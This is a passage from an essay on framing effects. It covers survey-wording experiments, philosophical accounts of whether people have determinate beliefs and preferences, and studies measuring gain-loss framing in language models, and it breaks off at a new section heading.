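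The same pattern appears within one person's answers. Koehler and colleagues told 115 people at Stanford about students who were each majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. The participants judged the probability of each major from one course the student had taken. Only seven people gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less. The totals were also higher for a course that suits all four majors, such as statistics, than for physics. No course can make all four majors more probable at once, because the student certainly has one of them.

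Perhaps the question itself was a hint, since a physician who sees appendicitis on a list might reasonably infer that somebody considers it a serious candidate, much as a shopper infers something from the word "lean". Redelmeier and colleagues have two good replies in the case of the heart patient. First, the physicians in Tel Aviv knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. Second, when 149 medical students judged either the probability that he would survive his hospital stay or the probability that he would die, the averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. If asking about an outcome were enough to make it seem more likely, that total should have been well above 100%. The replies are less convincing in the case of the actress, since someone had chosen the three extra diagnoses.

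Listing examples of a category can also lower its judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that atypical examples had this effect and typical ones made no difference. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", apparently because they thought of the listed diseases instead of more common causes of death. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, found that varied examples (a trip to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city") tend to produce higher estimates than similar ones (Warsaw, Budapest and Prague).

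Support theory is therefore wrong about the direction of some of these effects, but they are still effects of description on belief. The Stanford physicians put the chance of gastroenteritis at 31% or 16%, depending on the description. A correct diagnosis would show which estimate was better, but not which one they believed.

### Forbidding and not allowing

Opinions about what the law should be pose the same problem, which pollsters have known about for much longer. In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment in which half the respondents were asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy and the other half whether it should forbid them. According to *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, the Many Labs report, 62 percent would not allow the speeches but only 46 percent would forbid them. Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, gives 75 and 54 percent, which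 seem to leave out people with no opinion. On those figures, most people with an opinion opposed the speeches under both wordings, but at least a fifth of them would have switched sides if asked the other question.

The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran similar experiments in the 1970s, and the Many Labs project found an even larger effect than Rugg's. It does not occur with every topic, though, as Frankovic's American figures show:

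| Question | Would forbid | Would not allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speeches against democracy (published 1941) | 54% | 75% |
| Marriages between black and white people (1989) | 19% | 32% |
| A speech by an admitted communist (1989) | 34% | 35% |

Bartels saw no sensible way to choose between people's two answers about a communist's speech. By 1989 there was almost nothing to choose between.

One explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsh while "allow" can suggest approval, so people with moderate views say no to both. Experiments in Holleman's *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (1999) suggest that the wording affects how people fit their opinion to the available answers, rather than the opinion they arrive at. If so, a respondent may have a definite opinion, for instance that the speeches are disgraceful but the police should stay out of it, and dislike both ways of expressing it.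 The forbid and allow questions would then be poor evidence that people lack determinate opinions.

That explanation doesn't cover another of Schuman and Presser's experiments, in which the available answers stayed the same. In 1974 they asked Americans about someone who wanted to make a speech in their town against churches and religion. 65.8 percent said yes when asked whether he "should be allowed to speak", compared with 71.7 percent when asked whether he should be allowed "the freedom to speak".

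Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of Replication or Generalization?*, repeated this experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. The effect appeared in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. Silber and colleagues argue that it appears where freedom is an especially prominent value. The wording gives respondents no information about the speech, but may remind some of them of a principle they care about.

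### Too few opinions or too many reasons

The political scientist Philip Converse had offered a bleaker account in 1964, based on a survey that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Asked whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business, many people changed sides between interviews. Their answers matched about as well after four years as after two. If they had been changing their minds gradually, the answers should have matched less well after four.

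Converse pointed out that this is what would happen if a minority had fixed opinions and everyone else answered more or less at random. If 20 percent never change their answer and 80 percent toss a coin, then 60 percent (20 + 40) will give the same answer in any two interviews, however far apart. He concluded that a large part of the public had no real opinion on the matter and answered anyway.

Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same pattern among people with stable opinions, because random errors in reporting an opinion don't grow with time either. Neither random errors nor random answers can explain an effect of wording. To explain one, Converse's account needs a further assumption, such as that people without opinions tend to go along with whatever sounds agreeable.

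In 1992, John Zaller proposed instead that most people have many relevant thoughts, which he called considerations, but have never combined them into an overall opinion. A respondent answers from the few that come to mind, and the question's wording affects which ones do.

Suppose a woman has ten considerations about the speech against religion, six in favour of letting the man speak and four against. If she thinks of three at random and goes with the majority, she will say yes two-thirds of the time. If the word "freedom" guarantees that one particular favourable consideration comes to mind, she will say no only if the other two are both unfavourable. The probability of that is 4/9 × 3/8 = 1/6, so she will now say yes five-sixths of the time, even though her considerations haven't changed.

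Unlike Chater, who denies that people have stored beliefs, Zaller assumes that the considerations exist before the interview and help to explain the answer. He denies only that people usually have one true attitude on the issue as well. A count of six considerations against four need not be her true attitude, because it gives each of them equal weight, and she may never have decided how much her dislike of giving offence should count against her belief in free speech.

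### The order in which people think of things

Zaller describes how different thoughts can lead a person to different answers. In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Gold and List (2004) use logic to work out what must be true of the person's underlying views for this to happen.

In their model, a person has to decide whether to accept a target proposition, and on the way she considers some background propositions. She has an initial disposition towards each proposition, which is the judgment she would make if she considered it alone. (She need never have thought about it.) The frame determines the order in which she considers them, and she follows two rules:

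- If the propositions she has already accepted imply the new one, or imply its negation, she accepts that implication, even against her disposition.
- Otherwise, she follows her disposition.

Suppose the woman in the survey considers two background propositions: that the man only wants to state an opinion, and that if he only wants to state an opinion, he should be free to speak. Together they imply the target proposition, that he should be free to speak. Considering each proposition alone, she would accept both background propositions but reject the target, because she finds attacks on religion offensive. What she ends up believing therefore depends on which propositions she starts from.

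| Step | She starts with the background | She starts with the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Accepts that he only wants to state an opinion | Rejects that he should be free to speak |
| 2 | Accepts that if so, he should be free to speak | Accepts that he only wants to state an opinion |
| 3 | Accepts that he should be free to speak, because it follows | Rejects the "if" proposition, because it conflicts with steps 1 and 2 |

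Her judgments are consistent within each column, but she reaches opposite verdicts on the speech. Any two of her three initial dispositions are compatible, but all three together are not. Gold and List call such dispositions implicitly inconsistent because some of the propositions she is disposed to accept imply the target proposition and others imply its negation.

They prove that the order in which she considers propositions can reverse her verdict if and only if her dispositions are implicitly inconsistent in this way. If one set of propositions implies the target and another implies its negation, she will reach opposite verdicts depending on which set she considers first. Conversely, every verdict she reaches must rest on propositions she was disposed to accept, so if different orders lead to opposite verdicts, those propositions must conflict. The conflict may arise only among three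 or more propositions, so she could miss it even if she checked every pair of her opinions for contradictions.

A framing effect requires both an inconsistency and two wordings that lead a person to consider the propositions in different orders. Gold and List say that whether wordings do this needs more research. There is some evidence that they do with bets. Schkade and Johnson found in 1989 that people who reversed their preferences spent a larger share of their time looking at the payoffs when setting prices than when choosing.

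Gold and List also apply the model to the disease problem. They suppose that a person accepts two principles: that a programme certain to save some people is better than one that might save nobody, and that a programme certain to condemn some people is worse than one that might result in no deaths. Reading about lives saved leads her to apply the first principle and choose the sure programme, while reading about deaths leads her to apply the second and choose the gamble.

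This differs from the incomplete preferences that McKenzie and colleagues defend. Gold and List assume that she has no initial disposition to rank either programme above the other, but her principles imply both rankings rather than leaving the ranking open.

Probably few people hold principles as strict as these. Someone who accepted the first would save one person for certain rather than take an excellent chance of saving all 600. More plausibly, people think that saving some for certain counts in a programme's favour and that condemning some for certain counts against it. Those principles are consistent, and they don't imply either choice. The order in which a person thinks of them might still sway her, but her dispositions would no longer be inconsistent, so Gold and List's theorem would not explain her answers. The model fits best where people reason from firm rules, as they may about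 free speech, and less well where they weigh one consideration against another.

### What a person has in mind

A person can also respond to a frame without any conflict among her beliefs, because she isn't thinking about something she knows. In *The Logic of Framing Effects*, Berto and Özgün (2023) model this by distinguishing beliefs active in working memory, which holds what someone is thinking about now, from beliefs inactive in long-term memory. They also treat beliefs as having topics. If exactly 600 people are at risk, "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" are true in the same circumstances, but the first is about survival and the second is about death.

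Roughly, a person actively believes a proposition if it meets two conditions:

- It is true in every situation that she considers possible.
- Its topic is among those she has in mind.

Equivalent propositions are true in the same situations, so they always meet or fail the first condition together, but they can differ on the second. A participant who is thinking only about survival can actively believe that 200 people will be saved without actively believing that 400 will die.

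Gold and List's agent reaches opposite verdicts because her views conflict, whereas Berto and Özgün's agent may have no conflicting views. The second account seems to fit the physicians who overlooked appendicitis better. They knew that appendicitis causes pain in the lower right of the abdomen, and the longer list brought that knowledge to mind. The comparison is only approximate, because the physicians gave probabilities, while in Berto and Özgün's logic an agent either believes something or doesn't.

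To explain a person's choice, the logic also needs the assumption that she chooses on the basis of her active beliefs alone, so that a programme looks good when she has only its survivors in mind. Not thinking about the 400 deaths doesn't by itself make her choose the sure programme.

With that assumption, the account predicts that the framing effect will disappear once people read both halves of every outcome, because they then have both topics in mind. In DeKay's experiment the effect shrank but did not disappear. Inattention may explain much of the effect, but probably not all of it, unless some participants skipped half of the text. The logic also doesn't allow for people who think about both survival and death but never do the subtraction, because it treats them as if they had already worked out everything that follows.

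### Beliefs in separate fragments

In 1982, the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. As with the woman's opinions about the speech, any two of these beliefs are compatible, but all three together are not. Lewis proposed that his beliefs came in separate fragments, which guided him in different situations, so he never used all three at once.

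Andy Egan developed this view in 2008. He argued that fragments can be useful to people who pick up false beliefs easily, because an error in one fragment doesn't spread to everything else they think.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo connect fragments with the tasks that people use information for. Someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt", yet agree at once that "dreamt" is one. Does she know that there is such a word? Elga and Rayo would describe her with a table that lists the information available to her for each task. The table would show that she has the information when she has to check a word but not when she has to find one. On their view, we don't need to settle anything more about what she believes overall.

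The view also applies to framing, because a question about lives saved and a question about deaths are different tasks and may draw on different information. A physician may consider appendicitis when she reads it on a list of diagnoses but not when she has to think of diagnoses herself.

Aaron Norby objected in *Against Fragmentation* (2014) that human memory doesn't seem to divide neatly into fragments. What people can recall depends on many small details of their situation, so there may be no stable fragments to explain what they do. Framing effects strengthen this objection. Adding the single word "freedom" changed some Americans' answers, and other small changes would too. If every wording needs its own fragment, then appealing to fragments only redescribes people's answers without explaining them.

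Elga and Rayo can accept a very long table, because using one doesn't require the mind to be divided into neat compartments. But such a table is useful only to the extent that it contains patterns, such as her recognising words more easily than she comes up with them. Whether such a pattern is enough for her to count as believing something depends on what a belief is.

The accounts also attribute different beliefs to the same person, such as the woman who would let the man speak if the question mentioned freedom but would otherwise say no.

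| Account | What she determinately believes | What is not determinate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Converse | Nothing about the speech, if she is one of those who answer at random | Whether he should speak |
| Zaller | Her separate considerations | Her overall opinion |
| Gold and List | Each proposition, considered alone | Her verdict after reasoning, until something fixes the order |
| Berto and Özgün | Whatever her information supports, on topics she is thinking about or has stored | Nothing, although her active beliefs vary |
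| Elga and Rayo | The information available to her for each task | A single opinion that serves every task |

These accounts suggest different reactions if she sees both versions of the question together. If she had not been thinking about freedom, she should feel no pull towards her earlier answer once reminded of it. If her views are implicitly inconsistent, she will have to give one of them up and may not know which. Kahneman and Tversky's participants, who wanted to be consistent but still felt drawn to both of their answers, sound more like people in conflict than people who had forgotten something. The physicians may well have reacted differently, since a doctor who has overlooked appendicitis has no reason to keep ignoring it once someone mentions it.

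## How much consistency does a belief or preference require?

The argument from framing effects to missing preferences starts from the claim that a person who determinately prefers one option to another would choose it under any equivalent description. Whether that is true depends on what a preference is. Philosophers disagree about this, as they do about belief. Three imaginary people can serve as test cases:

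- Ruth chooses the sure programme in the disease problem when she reads about lives saved, and the gamble when she reads about deaths.
- Martin rates ground beef as leaner when he reads that it is 85% lean than when he reads that it is 15% fat.
- Helen would choose a programme that saves all 600 people over one that saves nobody, however anyone described the two.

### Beliefs and desires as the best interpretation

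According to interpretationism, to have certain beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that can be explained or predicted well by attributing them and assuming rationality. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) uses a Sherlock Holmes story to illustrate how well such attributions can work. Holmes wants to know where an opponent has hidden a photograph, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire". The opponent runs straight to the photograph. Holmes could predict this without knowing anything about her brain, because he knew that she wanted to keep the photograph and believed that fire would destroy it, and he could expect her to act sensibly.

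Donald Davidson argued that interpreters must assume rationality, because any single action fits countless combinations of belief and desire. Someone who drinks from a glass may want water and think the glass contains it, or want to die and think it contains poison. An interpreter can narrow these down only by supposing that the person's attitudes mostly fit together and make sense given her experience. Davidson concluded that anyone who attributes attitudes must find "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in them. He also doubted that anything could convince us that a man preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* at the same time.

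Davidson knew that people's choices can be circular, as when someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. He and Merrill Carlsmith had asked people to choose between every pair from a small set of options, and to repeat this in several later sessions. Some of the choices were circular at first, but the circles gradually disappeared, although nobody rewarded or corrected the participants. Davidson took this to show that making choices is enough to change later ones.

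His requirement applies to a person's attitudes as a whole, so he can allow that Ruth, who is sensible about most things, has made a mistake. But it is hard to say which of her choices was the mistake, because the two choices on their own favour neither programme.

For Daniel Dennett, a person has a belief or desire if attributing it to her helps to predict reliably what she will do, and there is no deeper fact behind that predictive success. If we attribute to Helen a desire to save lives, we can predict her choice under every wording, but if we attribute to Ruth a preference for the sure programme, we predict only one of her two choices correctly. We could predict both by saying that Ruth goes for whatever sounds better, but that describes how her mind works, not which programme she wants. By Dennett's standard, she seems to have no preference between them. Martin is easy to predict if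 we attribute to him the belief that people mostly say "lean" when beef is leaner than usual.

David Lewis imagined in 1974 that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked what would settle Karl's beliefs and desires. Two of his constraints are that an interpretation should attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs and desires that someone with his experience ought to have, and that these should give him good reasons for what he does. If no interpretation satisfies every constraint, the best compromise is correct, even if it includes some mistakes. If several compromises are equally good, there is no fact about which is right.

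Suppose we know only that Ruth chose the sure programme when she read about lives saved and the gamble when she read about deaths. She may prefer the sure programme and have misjudged it in the second case, or prefer the gamble and have misjudged it in the first. These interpretations are equally good, so her preference is indeterminate. Now suppose we also know that she immediately withdraws her choice of the gamble when she sees both versions together, and that she has always taken the safe course when other people's lives were at stake. The first interpretation is then clearly better, so she determinately prefers the sure programme, although she failed to choose it under one description.

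The argument's starting claim is therefore false on Lewis's account. A weaker claim is still plausible: if someone's choice between two options varies with how they are described, and nothing else about her favours either one, she has no determinate preference between them. To apply this to a real participant, researchers would need to know more about her than her two answers.

### How much irrationality an interpreter can allow

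In 1981, Stephen Stich objected to Dennett that people readily attribute inconsistent beliefs to one another. In his reply, Dennett discussed a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents instead of 13. Dennett thought there might be no fact about which false belief caused the mistake. The boy might have thought that 25 − 12 = 11, or that the lemonade cost 14 cents, or he might have had no belief that definite. But a slip in subtraction is hardly a reason to deny that he wants to give the right change. Ruth may have made a similar slip if she failed to subtract 200 from 600.

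Cherniak proposed a way to accommodate such slips in the same year. He compares three standards that a theory of belief might set:

- No rationality: a person believes whatever she would agree to. Someone who would "not allow" a speech but would not "forbid" it simply has both opinions. This standard makes attributing beliefs useless for predicting anything except what people will say.
- Ideal rationality: a person does everything that would serve her desires if her beliefs were true, and removes every inconsistency in her beliefs. Nobody with limited time and memory can do this. Someone who could would find most of mathematics trivial.
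- Minimal rationality: a person does some of the things that her beliefs and desires make appropriate, does not do too many inappropriate things, and removes some of her inconsistencies.

Cherniak argues that we can attribute beliefs to human beings, and learn something by doing so, only if the rationality we require of them is minimal. He thinks Davidson was wrong about circular preferences, because inconsistent preferences are sometimes the best explanation of what people say and do.

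Dennett had asked what could justify any particular standard short of perfection. Cherniak answers that the standard depends on the creature's psychology, especially on how hard it finds an inference and whether it has all the premises in mind. Suppose a man is thinking that his landlord will be angry if he plays the trumpet, and also that he is playing the trumpet. It would be very odd if he did not conclude that the landlord will be angry. If he has not yet put the two thoughts together, his failure to draw that conclusion is much less surprising. In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, Cherniak (1983) also argues that nobody can properly assess how rational a person's actions are without a theory of her memory.

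This standard is stricter for some framing effects than for others. The students in LeBoeuf and Shafir's study did other tasks between the two versions of the disease problem. Those who switched programmes probably did not have both choices in mind, so their inconsistency is an ordinary lapse and they can still have a preference. If Ruth sees the versions side by side, agrees that the programmes are the same and still wants to make both choices, she is more like the man who cannot see that his landlord will be angry, and it is much harder to credit her with an overall preference for either programme.

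Under minimal rationality, Ruth could have a preference despite her inconsistent choices, but this does not establish that she has one, or which programme it favours.

### Having part of a belief

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks some questions about what a person believes have no yes-or-no answer. *In Between* (2001) argues that people are often in a state between believing something and failing to believe it. On his account, summarised in *How in between cases of belief differ* (2015), to believe something is to be disposed to act and react, outwardly and inwardly, like a stereotypical believer, other things being equal.

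Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) reject the account in *Against dispositionalism*, but illustrate it with the belief that there is bourbon in the cabinet. Someone who believes this will go to the cabinet if she wants to make a Manhattan, and may feel disappointed if she finds only rye. People can have only some of the dispositions associated with a belief. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a mother says that her son does not smoke marijuana, but she is suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes, and would probably tell her therapist that she is worried. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all her dispositions, there is nothing further to discover about whether she really believes what she says about her son.

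Her sincerity does not settle the matter either. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely judge that all races are equally intelligent but are disposed to act as if they were not. He regards them, too, as in between believing this and not believing it. A participant who looks at both versions of the disease problem and sincerely says she prefers the sure programme might likewise be in between having that preference and lacking it.

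The account also applies to preferences. Someone who prefers the sure programme will typically choose it, recommend it to others, feel relieved if the government adopts it and defend it against critics. Helen fits this whole pattern. Ruth fits it when she thinks about survivors, but does the opposite when she thinks about deaths. She is in between preferring the sure programme and not preferring it, whereas someone who had never heard of the programmes would have no attitude towards them at all.

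Whether Martin believes that this beef is leaner than most depends on what changes besides his rating. He has the belief if reading "85% lean" would also lead him to buy the beef for a friend on a diet, and he would be surprised to learn that most beef is 95% lean. If only his rating changes, he has at most a small part of the belief. People may often have only part of such a belief, since the wording of food descriptions affects their attitudes much more than their intentions. But intentions also depend on things like price and habit, so a person's beliefs might change without changing their intentions.

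On this account, choosing an option under different descriptions is one part of preferring it. A voter who firmly supports a policy but ticks the wrong box on a confusing ballot paper still has nearly all of the pattern that makes up a preference, while one who changes sides whenever a pollster uses a different everyday word has much less of it. A determinate preference therefore doesn't have to show up under every equivalent description, but failures under ordinary descriptions count against having one.

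### A stored belief that does not always show

Schwitzgebel calls his account of belief "superficial" because it identifies a belief with a pattern in what people do and feel (Moore 2023, *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*). "Deep" accounts identify the belief with whatever causes that pattern. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend a deep account, on which believing something means having a mental representation of it, roughly like a sentence, stored in the right way.

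A representation is either stored or not, but people can have more or less access to it. It may come to mind easily or only with effort, and it may influence what they say without influencing what they do. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also think that people keep their beliefs in separate stores, and that beliefs in different stores can contradict each other. The worried mother may have stored both the belief that her son smokes and the belief that he does not, and may draw on only one of them when she speaks.

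This explains how a person could have a belief or preference all along and express it differently under each frame. Ruth's answers could come about in at least three ways:

- She has stored the principle that it is wrong to gamble with lives. The word "saved" brings it to mind, and the word "die" does not.
- She has stored two principles that conflict, as Gold and List suppose, and each wording brings a different one to mind.
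- She has stored only general aims, such as wanting people to live, and works out an answer each time.

In the first case she has a determinate preference but fails to act on it, so the argument's starting claim is false of her. In the other cases she probably has no determinate preference. Few people can have stored a ranking of these particular programmes, but the principle about gambling is general enough that someone could already hold it.

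Schwitzgebel would say that once we know how Ruth is disposed to act and feel, we know all there is to know about her preference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think there is more to find out, and that experiments can help. Retrieving a stored belief should take less time than inferring a new one. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should agree with that statement faster than with the statement that there are fewer than 127. A similar test might show whether people who read that 200 of the 600 will be saved also store the fact that 400 will die, or work it out only if asked. Testing for a stored preference this way would be harder, because a slow answer could also mean that the person is torn.

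The two accounts can also disagree about Martin. Suppose he infers from the word "lean" that the beef is leaner than most, while another shopper gives the same rating only because the word sounds pleasant. On the representational account, Martin has formed a new belief about the beef and the other shopper has not. On Schwitzgebel's account, their beliefs differ only if they would later act or feel differently.

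### Preferring and choosing

Economists often equate what people prefer with what they choose. The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends a version of this approach in *Reply to Hausman* (2023). She thinks researchers should attribute preferences to people only to describe how they choose in the situation under study, and then ask separately which mental states explain those choices.

On this approach, the argument's starting claim is true almost by definition. If Ruth's choice between the programmes depends on the wording, she has no preference between the programmes themselves. A researcher could instead treat each wording as a separate option, and say that she prefers "200 people will be saved" to the gamble and the gamble to "400 people will die". This describes her choices accurately. But on either description, the conclusion means only that Ruth's choices vary with the wording, which we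 already knew.

False beliefs also make it hard to equate preferences with choices. A diner who orders soup because she thinks the fish has run out may still prefer the fish.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has a more demanding view. According to *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), he thinks a person prefers one thing to another if she ranks it higher after considering everything she thinks bears on its value. Preferences in this sense are overall evaluations, more like judgments than feelings. Someone who thinks only about the survivors has evaluated only part of what matters to her, so her choice may not match her preference. If thinking about the deaths as well would lead Ruth to rank one programme higher, she prefers that programme, even if she picked the other. If it would not lead her to any ranking, she has no preference.

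Infante and colleagues give an example in which people clearly choose against their preferences. Energy companies sell the same electricity under different tariffs, and when the tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. These customers still determinately prefer a lower bill, and would choose it if the companies printed the final price, so the starting claim is false of them.

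### Is there a consistent person underneath?

If people can fail to choose what they prefer, perhaps everyone who responds to a frame has a consistent preference that the frame obscures. Many behavioural economists reason roughly this way, treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Hausman calls this "preference purification". Infante and colleagues object that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

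They argue that the tariffs are a special case because anyone can rank them by price without knowing anything about the customer. Most framed choices can't be ranked without knowing something about the person choosing. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who already owned a mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it which price is wrong.

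Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which the staff have displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but makes no reasoning errors, forgets nothing and has complete self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but his values may still not settle which is better. If he also feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front of the counter, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. In that case, correcting all of Joe's mistakes would not make his choices depend any less on the display.

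Hausman responded to the critique in *On the Econ within* (2016). According to his critics, he argues that we can identify Joe's preference without imagining a perfect reasoner inside him. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then health and appearance matter more to him than sweets do. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *‘On the Econ within’* that Joe may regret the cake when he sees his waistline in the mirror, but would have regretted the fruit if he had been hungry in the cafeteria and unable to afford the cake. Asking Joe which moment reflects his true self may not help, since his answer could depend on where he is when we ask.

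Regret is good evidence of a preference if the person always regrets the same choice, but in Infante and colleagues' version of the story, Joe does not. Hausman's test therefore works for some people and not for others. This fits their conclusion that there is no general reason to expect consistent preferences beneath inconsistent choices, which leaves open that some people have them.

Even when someone does settle on a consistent answer, it may not be one that he had all along. The statistician Leonard Savage had to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and separately between Gambles 3 and 4. He preferred 1 and 4, which conflicts with the theory of rational choice that he himself defended. He then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

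| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

In each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in both gambles, so Savage ignored them. Both choices then came down to a certain $500,000 or a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain money, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but point out that he had decided to trust his reaction to a new description. He could instead have trusted his original reaction to Gambles 3 and 4 and revised his choice between 1 and 2.

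*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons, so it does not have to describe SuperReasoner's thoughts. But Ruth could make her attitudes fit together by changing either answer, so structural rationality does not show which programme she prefers.

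The accounts therefore give different verdicts on Ruth and Martin:

| Account | Ruth, who switches programmes | Martin, who rates "lean" beef higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best overall interpretation (Davidson, Lewis) | No determinate preference, unless something else about her favours one programme | A determinate belief, based on the speaker's choice of words |
| Predictive success (Dennett) | No preference, because attributing one does not predict her choices | A determinate belief, if attributing it predicts what he does |
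| Pattern of dispositions (Schwitzgebel) | In between | Depends on what changes besides his rating |
| Stored representation (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | Depends on what she has stored | A new belief if he made an inference, but not if he only liked the word |
| Choice (Thoma) | No preference between the programmes as such | No verdict, because he has not chosen anything |
| Overall evaluation (Hausman) | Depends on whether considering everything would lead her to a ranking | No verdict, because how lean the beef is isn't a question of preference |

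Ruth's switching is enough to show that she has no preference only under the accounts based on prediction and choice. Under the others, we would need more facts about her to tell whether she has one.

### From one missing preference to none at all

All the accounts agree that Helen has a determinate preference for saving 600 people over saving nobody. She chooses to save them under every description, she would defend that choice and regret its opposite, and no amount of further thought would change her mind. Ruth would make the same choice. She may have no determinate preference between the two programmes in the disease problem, but she clearly has one between saving everybody and saving nobody, so indeterminacy in the first case would not show that she has no determinate preferences at all.

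The framing effect depends on a preference that does not vary with the frame. "Saved" makes a programme sound good to Ruth and "die" makes it sound bad because she would rather people lived, whichever wording she reads. Without that settled preference, it would be hard to explain why the wording sways her as it does. The experimenters also have to assume that she believes 600 people are at risk and understands what a one-third chance is. As Davidson's argument suggests, we can make sense of a person's inconsistency on one question only if we take many of her other attitudes for granted.

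As a rough estimate, prospect theory suggests that the problem might be confined to a small range of choices. It predicts a reversal only when the sure programme saves between about 172 and 221 people, which is about 50 of the 601 possible numbers, or roughly 8 percent. The estimates behind that range come from choices about money and describe a typical person, so the range could be much wider for some people.

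The range probably has no exact boundaries. As the number saved for certain rises from 172 to 600, there may be no exact point at which Ruth begins to have a determinate preference for the sure programme. But she would still have one at 600, just as a man with no hair is bald even though there is no exact point at which a man becomes bald.

There is no evidence that an equivalent description would reverse Helen's choice, though someone could insist that researchers would find one for any choice if they looked hard enough. Even if a long and confusing description did lead her to pick the programme that saves nobody, the natural conclusion would be that she had misunderstood it, like the customers who pick an expensive tariff.

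Local indeterminacy can still matter a great deal. People argue most about policies when there is a lot to be said on both sides, and many people may lack a determinate preference on those policies. Bartels's conclusion that citizens have "attitudes but not preferences" could therefore be right about some election issues, perhaps including the Houston ballot on affirmative action. But a voter whose answer depended on the wording of that ballot might still have preferred a city that hires people fairly to one that doesn't, however that choice was worded.

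## Do language models show framing effects, and do they resemble human ones?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by predicting what comes next, based on patterns in an enormous amount of earlier writing. A person who has answered one version of the disease problem tends to remember her answer, which makes it hard to find out what she would have said about the other. Researchers can avoid this difficulty with a model by starting every conversation with no memory of the last, and they can measure how often it picks each option under each wording.

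### Gains and losses

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested six models for framing effects, using four scenarios about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each scenario offered a sure option that saved a third of what was at risk and a gamble that saved all or none of it. Every scenario had a gain version and a loss version, and each model answered each version 30 times.

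| Model | Chose the sure option, gain version | Chose the sure option, loss version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% |

All six models shifted in the same direction as people do, and five shifted further than the roughly 28 points that the Many Labs project found. Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students, who showed a gap of 19 points when they had read little or nothing extra about the options. But the students saw each topic in only one version, with the losses always last, so the gap could partly reflect the topics or the order.

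The gap also varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, when Chandramouli and Gernand used paraphrases that kept the numbers and the gain or loss wording.

In other runs, the models could first read up to four short cards about the options. This reduced the gap in 17 of 18 comparisons. The cards mentioned both what each option would save and what it would lose, as do the complete descriptions that shrink the effect in people. However, most cards also gave reasons to avoid the gamble, which alone could have reduced the gap.

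These six models answered without writing out any reasoning. *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), compares 20 models with 360 people. It seems to show that models trained to reason first, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are insensitive to whether a choice involves gains or losses, but its "frames" are different bets rather than two descriptions of the same bet. One choice is between an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and a sure $3,500, and its counterpart is between an 80% chance of losing $5,000 and a sure loss of $3,500. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it takes the gamble in the first case and the sure loss in the second, as anyone who cared only about average payoffs would. Someone who dislikes risk could choose the sure amount both times without contradicting herself.

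The experiment therefore shows that reasoning models come close to maximising average payoffs, but not that they treat equivalent descriptions alike. In the disease problem, the options have the same average outcome, so a model that maximises the average could choose either one.

Framing also affects the advice models give. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, gave seven models high-stakes questions that stated the same probability as a gain or as a loss. The type of recommendation changed in 32.4 percent of cases, more often than when they repeated the same question. Most changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few were outright reversals. Restating the probabilities in a standard form substantially reduced the effect.

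### A vote on who survives

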